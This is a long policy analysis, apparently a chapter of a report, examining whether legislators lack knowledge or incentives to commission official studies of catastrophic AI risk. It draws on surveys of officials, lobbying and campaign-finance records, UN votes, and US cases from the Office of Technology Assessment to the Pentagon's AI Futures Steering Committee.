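The 18-point rise in support for regulation is real, since chance would rarely produce a gap above about 6 points between two samples of this size. But the survey did not track the same people over time, so it cannot show who changed their mind or whether ChatGPT was the reason.

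The officials mostly worried about familiar harms. Over both years, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation, while 48 percent expected fewer local jobs and 17 percent expected more. The question closest to catastrophic risk was about war between great powers; 56 percent thought AI would make such a war more likely, and 24 percent said they did not know.

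A little over half of the officials (the paper gives both 52 and 54 percent) did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. But 57 percent also thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to prepare.

Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about what AI would do, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulating it. This also suggests that the problem is more than a lack of information. Teaching officials about the risks may change what they expect AI to do without changing which policies they support.

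British members of Parliament gave similar answers about their own knowledge. In a YouGov survey published in June 2023, 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society (Appraise, *MP survey 2023*, 2023). Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy, commissioned the survey. It covered just over 100 MPs, so the second figure could be off by about 8 percentage points. The government had just left AI regulation to existing regulators, but only 6 percent of the MPs thought those regulators had the necessary skills (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*).

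### The shortage of expertise in Congress

Congressional staff complained about a lack of expertise well before the current wave of AI. In a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, 81 percent of senior staff said access to nonpartisan policy expertise within the legislature was very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with their access. The question covered every policy area, so it measures a general weakness that AI has since made worse.

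Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (June 2026) describes the same gap. In it, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says staff come to him because their boss wants "to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. He thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right. Hammond's organization trains congressional staff in AI policy, so it has a stake in this claim, but the basic complaint matches what staff said a decade earlier. Where Congress has no experts of its own, AI companies brief it instead.

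Legislators' knowledge of AI soon goes out of date. In 2023 and 2024 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held three closed briefings for all senators and nine forums on AI. Many of the advances senators heard about are now obsolete, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

Congress could fix much of this if it wanted to. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports on technical subjects for congressional committees over 23 years. Congress abolished the office in a drive for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, estimates that an equivalent today would cost closer to $100 million, still a tiny share of the federal budget. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a technology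 assessment team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Kosar told Transformer that Congress can fund its support agencies as much as it likes but does not seem to want to. Voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more, even when they know what they are missing. If he is right, Congress lacks knowledge partly because of these incentives, and a campaign that only supplies information will have to keep supplying it.

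### Counting the members who talk about AGI

Surveys of national legislators on these questions are scarce, so several people have counted what members of Congress say in public. The three counts in the table below, all from 2026, use different tests and methods.

In January, *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) used one AI model to search for each member of Congress's statements on AI and another to score them. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, though about a third of those Roe listed were mainly concerned with beating China rather than with safety. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Roe spot-checked the scores and thought them reasonable but noisy.

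*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) reports that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by the middle of the year. The number appears to come from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The post's author runs CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The count supports the post's case for spending more on this kind of work, both because 40 is only 7 percent of Congress and because the number is growing.

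The growth estimate calls for more caution than the count. The estimated doubling time is roughly 5.5 months, starting from "a handful" in early 2023. But going from five members to 40 takes only three doublings, which over that period works out at more than a year each. The faster rate might describe recent growth, but not the whole period.

In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress, or 30 percent of all members, who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of grading. Amram then checked almost all the senators but was less thorough with the House. Amram favors congressional action and found the result encouraging.

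| Count | Date | Members | What they had to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe | January 2026 | About 20 | Made statements that take AGI seriously |
| *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* | Mid-2026 | 40 | Publicly discussed AGI or loss of control |
| Amram | November 2026 | 162, in the next Congress | Made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously |

These numbers do not form a trend line, but the last jump is too large to come only from differences in definition, and it followed a burst of public alarm. In September, Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the reaction as panic. Individual members also shifted their positions. Roe's January list described Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as mostly concerned about losing a race to China. By December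 she was proposing a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modeled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology after 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

Discussing a risk also doesn't mean acting on it. The CeSIA post sorts policymakers into four levels. At level 0 they know that serious people see a big problem, at level 1 they are convinced of it, at level 2 they push for safety, and at level 3 they push even when it harms their own interests or leaves them isolated. The author put the public discussions behind the count of 40 at levels 0 and 1, and could find roughly three members of Congress at level 3. These are one advocate's judgments, but the gap between 40 and roughly three is large.

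### What voters say when asked, and what they bring up

Americans say they are worried about AI in almost every poll on the subject. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek reported in December 2026, 91 percent wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported on a February 2025 poll showing that the British public wanted far stricter AI rules than its government did.

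These polls measure prompted concern, which is how people answer once somebody has raised the subject. AI has ranked far lower on salience, which is how readily people think of it themselves. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that around 1 percent of Americans named AI when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem. It also reports that AI barely appeared in most polls of voters' priorities as of mid-2026, far behind prices, immigration, health care and crime, although AI's salience was rising fast. Polls that offer a fixed list of answers can exaggerate the gap. Pew's February 2025 ranking of 24 national problems did not include AI, which may reflect the pollster's choice of options as much as the public's indifference.

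If 91 percent of voters want AI guardrails but only 1 percent would name AI as the top problem, legislators can disappoint nearly all of these voters, who may still vote based on other issues. The 91 percent figure is also vague, since a "guardrail" could mean age checks on a chatbot or a limit on superintelligence. Respondents give up nothing by supporting one in a poll, so the figure doesn't show that anyone wants to pay for a study.

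People worry less about catastrophic risk from AI than about its other harms, even when pollsters ask about it directly. In August 2024, Pew found 66 percent of Americans highly concerned about misinformation from AI and 56 percent about job losses. In June 2025, YouGov found 43 percent concerned about human extinction. The pollsters asked different questions ten months apart, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

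AI may have become more important to voters since then. Senator Bernie Sanders said after the November 2026 midterm elections that it had become a major campaign issue all over the country. Sanders is not a neutral observer, because he wants to ban superintelligence, and candidates can talk about an issue a lot without voters ranking it first. But the attention had some effect in Congress, where two Democrats and a Republican moved to set up the first House caucus on the safety of advanced AI.

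### Missing knowledge or missing incentives

Lack of knowledge is part of the problem. Local officials and British MPs said they did not know enough about AI. Many members of Congress had said nothing substantial about it by January 2026, so some had probably given it little thought. The number of members willing to talk about the danger then rose quickly once it was in the news.

Members of Congress still disagreed about what to do after learning more about AI. A few days after Solender reported panic in Congress, eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported little agreement over whether or how to intervene. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also reported little consensus, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. Some members blame Congress itself. At a House roundtable in April, Representative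 Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by Rep. Dave Min's office. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican from Kentucky, pointed to the industry's money, writing on X that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".

Other members have heard the warnings and do not believe them. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that in September, Republicans dismissed apocalyptic predictions as a money grab by AI companies. More information from the same companies is unlikely to persuade these legislators. In principle, an official study by people with no financial interest in AI should appeal especially to them.

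A legislator also doesn't have to believe in catastrophe to support a study. At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us". He then urged the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research", arguing that people need to know much more about how the models work.

On balance, the evidence suggests that members lack both knowledge of the danger and incentives to act on it, and that the lack of incentives is probably harder to fix. Members can learn about a danger in a few weeks, as many seem to have done in September 2026, but this has not yet given them a reason to take political risks.

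Self-reports cannot settle the matter, because officials can benefit from either answer. Saying "I don't understand AI" gives an official an excuse for doing nothing, while saying "I'm terrified" lets an official take credit for concern without voting for anything. The survey questions described here also covered regulation and expected harms, but not whether officials would order, pay for or publish an official study. Someone could favor strict rules and see no need for more research, or oppose regulation and want a study first. What legislators sponsor and fund after they learn about the risk would be better evidence than their survey answers.

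## The arguments and lobbying against official studies

Opponents of official work on AI risk argue that the danger is too speculative to assess, that official alarm would slow the country in its race with rivals, that studies lead to bad regulation, and that AI companies already do the testing. Most people who make these arguments have regulation in mind, and some of them support studies. The same argument can be strong against a licensing law but weak against a report.

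### Is the danger too speculative?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has called warnings of an existential threat "complete B.S." Two other pioneers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have issued those warnings. The best argument against an official study applies even if LeCun is wrong. When leading scientists disagree this much about an event that has never happened, a study has little evidence to settle the dispute. Its participants would be guessing, and government publication would make their guesses look like findings. RAND's researchers gave this argument some support when they doubted that even a structured survey of experts would work for AI.

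But this is an argument against publishing a single probability, which a study can leave out. Researchers can study what AI models can do now, how a failure would spread and who could stop it. Some of those questions already have partial answers. AI systems match or exceed experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons, such as troubleshooting virology lab protocols, and criminal groups use AI in cyberattacks.

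Waiting also carries risks, which is the other half of the "evidence dilemma". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the first report of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, from July 2026. The report found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. If nobody runs the tests, the risk will look just as speculative in five years. The objection is still a fair warning against vague assignments, because a committee told to "assess superintelligence" with no data and no access to models would probably return guesses.

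### Would official alarm help rivals?

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that US Vice President JD Vance argued at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". There is a strategic argument behind this position. The Chatham House researchers describe the hope that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage its rivals could not match. If that is right, losing a few months could matter more than a modest reduction in the risk of accidents. Official alarm might cause such a delay even without a new law, because investors hesitate, voters turn against data centers and engineers spend their time answering government questions. Rivals would also see any published list of weaknesses.

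The direct cost of a study is tiny compared with what AI labs spend. When the UK announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major AI labs spend in a week. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power also has more reason than most to find out whether it can control its own AI systems. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone argues that monitoring AI can be useful even to governments with little interest in safety, because it helps them spot useful applications and defend against foreign threats.

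The indirect cost is harder to dismiss, since public hostility did hurt the industry in 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that after voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centers in November, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect temporary bans that could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US capacity. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the public anger to the data centers themselves and to fears for jobs. Official reports on catastrophic risk do not seem to have contributed much to it, and governments can keep the most sensitive findings in a classified annex.

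### Do studies lead to bad regulation?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses leading AI companies of using safety warnings for regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest firms shape rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, is more concerned that rules written before anyone understands a technology can lock early mistakes into law. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

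Opponents can point to a case in which a study led to voluntary rules. The G7 group of wealthy democracies set up the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 to study generative AI, and by the end of the year it had produced a code of conduct for developers that covered risks ranging from biological threats to misinformation. The Action Plan later attacked "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". Kraus writes that some Republicans see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Legislators who expect a study of bioweapons to lead to rules about online speech have a reason to stop it early.

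A study can also weaken the case for a rule, though, by finding that a danger is small or that existing law covers it. Legislators who have no study will still regulate after a frightening incident, and probably less carefully. The worry about big companies applies mainly to licenses and compulsory tests, which cost a startup more in proportion to its income than they cost Google. A report costs the startup nothing unless it has to hand over data. Without an independent study, legislators have to get their facts from the largest companies, which makes capture easier. Researchers can also leave policy recommendations out of a study, as the co-chairs of the UN panel did because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

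The Trump administration has treated study and regulation as separate matters, which suggests that people who oppose regulating AI will order a study of it when they can set the terms. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order never directly mentions testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding which models it covers. CAISI had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a month before the order. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the administration's Super Intelligence Force used its first meeting to commission a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control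 of models.

### Do companies already know enough?

In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding European rules for general-purpose AI and argued for voluntary self-regulation. Serious arguments also support leaving assessment to the companies, which have the models, training records and engineers, and can test a system months before any outsider sees it. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A government team with far less computing power might repeat the companies' tests badly, and would give thieves another place to steal a model from.

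The Chatham House researchers accept that companies know more than officials, and see this as the problem. Agencies rely on voluntary reporting and access, and cannot compel developers to disclose all their safety tests. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold what they know about a system's capabilities, and security reasons to keep its vulnerabilities secret. Officials therefore have reason to seek access to what the companies know.

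Company tests also have a narrower purpose, usually to determine whether a product is fit to release. A developer cannot find out in its own lab whether hospitals could keep working through a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, or who in government would take charge. But the objection does show that a useful government study needs skilled staff and access to the models. If the government has neither, its report will mostly repeat what the companies have published.

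### Refusals on the record

International assessments are a good test of these objections because governments have to sign or vote. Countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, who chairs the report, and his colleagues say that the experts who wrote the 2026 edition had full discretion over its content. The first edition, in 2025, listed the US Department of Commerce among its backers. In February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version.

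The Commerce Department did not respond when a reporter asked about the decision, so the reason is unclear. American officials may have disliked the report's contents, or wanted to avoid international commitments in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization a month earlier. The report came out anyway, with support from the UK, China and the EU.

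The United States explained its objections to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on February 12, 2026, the US delegation asked for a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2. Its representative called the panel and a related series of talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

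The panel's job is to write an annual report summarizing existing research, and it cannot regulate anything. The US statement therefore raised the objections about both rivals and regulation against a panel that only reviews research. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine abstained only because it thought a Russian nominee had a conflict of interest.

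Fifteen months earlier, different countries had resisted a panel on the effects of nuclear war.

| Decision | Date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war panel, in committee | November 1, 2024 | 144 | 3 (France, Russia, UK) | 30 |
| Nuclear war panel, in the full Assembly | December 24, 2024 | 136 | 3 (France, Russia, UK) | 29 |
| Members of the AI panel | February 12, 2026 | 117 | 2 (Paraguay, US) | 2 (Tunisia, Ukraine) |

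The committee figures come from the United Nations' *In 78 Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts on Nuclear Weapons*. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) shows that the United States, which had abstained in committee, did not vote in December.

The UK's ambassador, David Riley, explained its opposition to the panel on nuclear war by saying that the world had long known the facts and that a panel "could not produce 'new' evidence". In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, he also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and mentioned its cost. Opponents can therefore reject a study because too much is already known, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint that AI risk is too speculative.

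The claim that there was nothing to learn is doubtful. The UN had last studied the effects of nuclear war in the 1980s. In 2023 the US National Academies found that the Pentagon's models concentrated on immediate effects and military objectives, and that fires, nuclear winter and social consequences needed more research. *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (Diaz-Maurin, 2024) also quotes Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command, who told a National Academies committee that America should not give Russia and China the impression that environmental concerns had left it "self-deterred". On that view, the findings would do harm, because a threat is less credible once everyone knows how much carrying it out would hurt the country that made it.

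This is a clear example of the uncomfortable knowledge that Rayner described, though Yeaw was not speaking for the British government, which gave other reasons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, Britain and France also reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no. This suggests that they cared about more than the expense.

Countries sometimes support studies of the things that make them powerful. China has nuclear weapons and the second-largest AI industry, and it voted for both panels. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, thought the nuclear vote helped China look more responsible than its rivals. A government that supports a panel can still ignore its report, so a yes vote is also weak evidence that the government wants to know what the panel finds.

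### What lobbying records show

More than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all US federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, up 168 percent in three years, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supports AI regulation, counted anyone whose filings mentioned AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles. Software and services companies accounted for 30 percent of these lobbyists. The rest worked for industries such as health care, media, finance and defense, according to the group's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*.

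Spending on AI lobbying has also grown. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent on a year earlier. The two analyses probably counted different kinds of payment, because a 36 percent rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in early 2025, more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government described as a record in the last quarter of that year. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than either total.

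Chatham House reports that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose by over 50 percent in four years, to $175 million in 2025. The European Commission publishes a list of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, which can show that one company met them more often than another, but not what the company asked for or whether the officials agreed.

None of these numbers measures opposition to official studies, because a US lobbying filing lists a subject but need not give the client's position on it. A hospital chain asking how Medicare will pay for AI diagnosis counts as an AI client, and so would a company asking Congress to give CAISI more money. Anthropic, which supports stronger safeguards, was among the biggest spenders in early 2026.

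France's reversal on the EU's AI Act comes closer to showing influence. France had proposed extending the act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it opposed binding rules for them. In between, the French startup Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister and a founding member of President Macron's party, and he warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Kraus thinks industry lobbying probably contributed. The timing and the personal connection make that plausible, but Macron had promoted startups since 2017 and might have protected a national champion without prompting. The dispute was also over regulation, so it is weak evidence of whether France would have opposed a study.

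### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, although Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.

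*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups campaigning for AI safety or against the industry's power outspent pro-industry groups, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, out of the $72.3 million that AI-focused super PACs had spent by November 6. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which uses a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

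Much of the money went to a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Despite the larger spending on his side, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a group that supports regulating AI and data centers, won all six races in which it spent money. Hiscott and Hendrycks belong to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the issue, but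 they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. In one poll they cite, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a big influence on their choice, but more named corruption or the cost of living. Democrats won by a landslide, so a group that opposed vulnerable Republicans could have won every race it entered without changing any result.

Super PACs can easily inflate their win rates by backing favorites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

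The money may have had an effect even where the donors lost races. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from legislators' fear of them. If a member of Congress quietly drops a bill to avoid an $8 million campaign like the one against Bores, election results will not show it. Spending on safe seats can make the money look more influential than it was, because it may simply have rewarded people who already agreed with the donor.

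The lobbying totals and campaign accounts for AI don't directly show that lobbying stopped an official study. A researcher would need more specific evidence, such as a provision that disappeared from a draft bill after a company asked for its removal. The dispute over gun research left evidence of that kind when Congress took $2.6 million from the CDC's studies.

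## United States studies of catastrophic AI risk

American officials have tried several ways of getting expert advice on dangerous technology. Congress ran its own advisory office and then closed it. Since 2018, Congress has used the annual defense bill to create a temporary commission, order a one-time assessment and set up a Pentagon committee. The State Department hired a small company to write a report, and the Commerce Department built a center that tests AI models.

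| Case | Sponsor and legal vehicle | Framing | Cost | Product | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Congress, through its own statute | Neutral advice on technology | $22 million a year at the end | About 750 reports | Committees relied on it until Congress stopped paying |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | Congress, through the 2019 defense bill | Competition with China | Up to $10 million at first | A 756-page report with draft laws | Congress adopted many proposals |
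| RAND assessment, 2024 | Congress, through the 2023 defense bill | Preparing for any catastrophe | No sum in the law | An assessment of six threats | No major AI decision followed |
| Gladstone AI report, 2024 | State Department, through a contract | A danger comparable to nuclear weapons | $250,000 | A 247-page action plan | The government did not adopt it |
| AI Futures Steering Committee, 2026–2027 | Congress, through the 2026 defense bill | Military readiness and rivals | No dedicated money | A report due January 31, 2027 | Too early to judge |
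| CAISI, since 2023 | Commerce Department, with no statute of its own | Safety at first, then security and competitiveness | Up to $10 million for 2026 | Tests of AI models | Agencies and AI developers use the results |

### The office that Congress closed

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the closest Congress has come to having a permanent team that could have studied loss of control over AI, though it closed long before that became a political issue. Committees requested studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether to approve them. Staff then worked on each study with a panel of outside experts and interested groups, often for more than a year. Their reports usually described options and the likely effects of each, and left the choice to legislators.

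The Office of Technology Assessment was able to study a catastrophe with almost no past cases. In 1979, at the request of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, it published *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which estimated deaths under several kinds of attack. Its staff warned that the effects they could not calculate were at least as important as those they could. RAND's researchers faced a similar difficulty with AI in 2024.

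OTA made enemies despite its even-handed procedures. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He concluded that a near-perfect defense was too unlikely to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it. Some conservatives regarded the office as hostile from then on.

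When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they argued for closing OTA mostly to save money. They had promised to shrink the government and wanted to start with Congress itself. They said other congressional agencies and universities could do the work, and critics complained that OTA's reports often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform. It is hard to tell how much the old grievance mattered. The office was easy to cut in any case, because it served only legislators and had no voters or industry to defend it.

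Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so it could bring the office back with a single line in a spending bill. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against spending $2.5 million to restart it. The next year House appropriators put $6 million for OTA in their draft bill. But in November 2019 a review that Congress had requested from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service instead, and a month later Congress left the money out of the final law. GAO had already set up its technology assessment team, so members who wanted technical advice had a cheaper alternative, and the rest could justify dropping the subject.

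### A commission that called for more AI

Congress gave the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence a much narrower job than OTA's, and more influential members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The 2018 law required the commission to consider what the United States needed to do to stay ahead in AI. The risks of military AI, including the danger that it could escalate a conflict, were one of several topics the law listed.

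In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the government to double its spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also drafted legislation, so a sympathetic member of Congress could introduce a recommendation without writing the bill. Congress started adopting their ideas before the final report came out. For example, the defense bill for fiscal 2021 allowed the Pentagon to create a senior steering committee on emerging technology, which the commission had proposed.

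The commission paid little attention to loss of control, but it recommended that the United States publicly commit to letting only humans authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The Biden administration made the US commitment in 2022, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other officials and campaigners had pressed for the same thing, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

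Schmidt's commission is the clearest American case of an AI study that led to action, but most of its recommendations were easy to accept. More research money and more military AI suited the armed services, the companies and members of Congress worried about China. Its success is weak evidence of how Congress would respond to a study that recommended slowing AI development.

### Two reports on catastrophe

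Two official reports in 2024 dealt with the worst outcomes. Congress had ordered the first through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had attached to the defense bill for fiscal 2023. The act listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and abrupt climate change. It didn't name AI, but it also covered threats from emerging technologies, and of these Willis and colleagues at RAND assessed AI. The Department of Homeland Security could commission the study without a separate appropriation because RAND already ran a research center for the department.

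The RAND team concluded that AI could make several other catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war and pandemics. The team wanted better evidence before anyone wrote plans specific to AI, so officials who read the report had no urgent decision to make about AI. The study's mandate covered six very different dangers. That breadth had probably helped the law pass, because a senator who doubted that AI could threaten civilization might still want a plan for a pandemic, but it also meant that AI got only one chapter's worth of attention.

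In late 2022 the State Department gave Gladstone AI, a four-person company, a $250,000 contract to study the security risks of advanced AI. The company's researchers spent over a year on the study and spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at the leading AI labs. Their report, *Defense in Depth*, published in March 2024, compared the dangers to those of nuclear weapons and warned that in the worst case AI could threaten human extinction. The researchers wanted Congress to make it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, to require government permission to train somewhat smaller ones, and to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

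The report carried a notice that it did not necessarily reflect the government's views, and the government did not adopt the plan. No law had ordered the study, so no committee was waiting for it and no official had to reply. The proposals also went far beyond what most of Washington was considering. Combining an assessment with such a drastic plan may have hurt the chances of *Defense in Depth*, since a reader could reject the evidence to avoid the policy. The researchers presumably thought a mild recommendation would not match the danger they had described.

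Requiring permission has since become a less unusual idea. By December 2026 there was a Senate bill that would require federal approval before an advanced model is released. Much had happened in AI over those two and a half years, so the bill does not show that the Gladstone report persuaded anyone.

### From an AGI committee to an AI Futures committee

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Five months later Congress enacted a revised version as Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The two texts set the same deadline for establishing the committee and include many of the same members, but they differ in several ways.

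| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI, with a definition | AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, with no definition of AGI |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse |
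| Human override | Not mentioned | An assessment of whether people can override AI |
| Resources | Included loans and purchase commitments to help adopt AGI | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that says it helped shape the provision, traces the final version to separate sections in the House and Senate defense bills. The name may have changed because Congress merged the two sections, or because members found "AGI" too speculative. Despite the new name, the enacted text goes further on human control than the original, so the removal of a term from a draft is weak evidence that someone blocked a study.

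Section 1535 requires the committee to do six things. It must write a policy for evaluating and governing future AI systems, forecast how AI might reach AGI, and assess where rival countries are heading with AI. It must also assess how AI could affect commanders who come to rely on it, draw up a strategy for adopting advanced AI safely, and find ways to defend against an adversary that uses it. The section does not require a contingency plan for loss of control. The closest requirement is an assessment of human override, which the committee could meet by writing a few pages about off switches.

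The deputy secretary of defense leads the committee jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. If they agree on something, they can probably make it happen. But they have very little time, and Congress gave them no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, warn that officials this senior may hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later.

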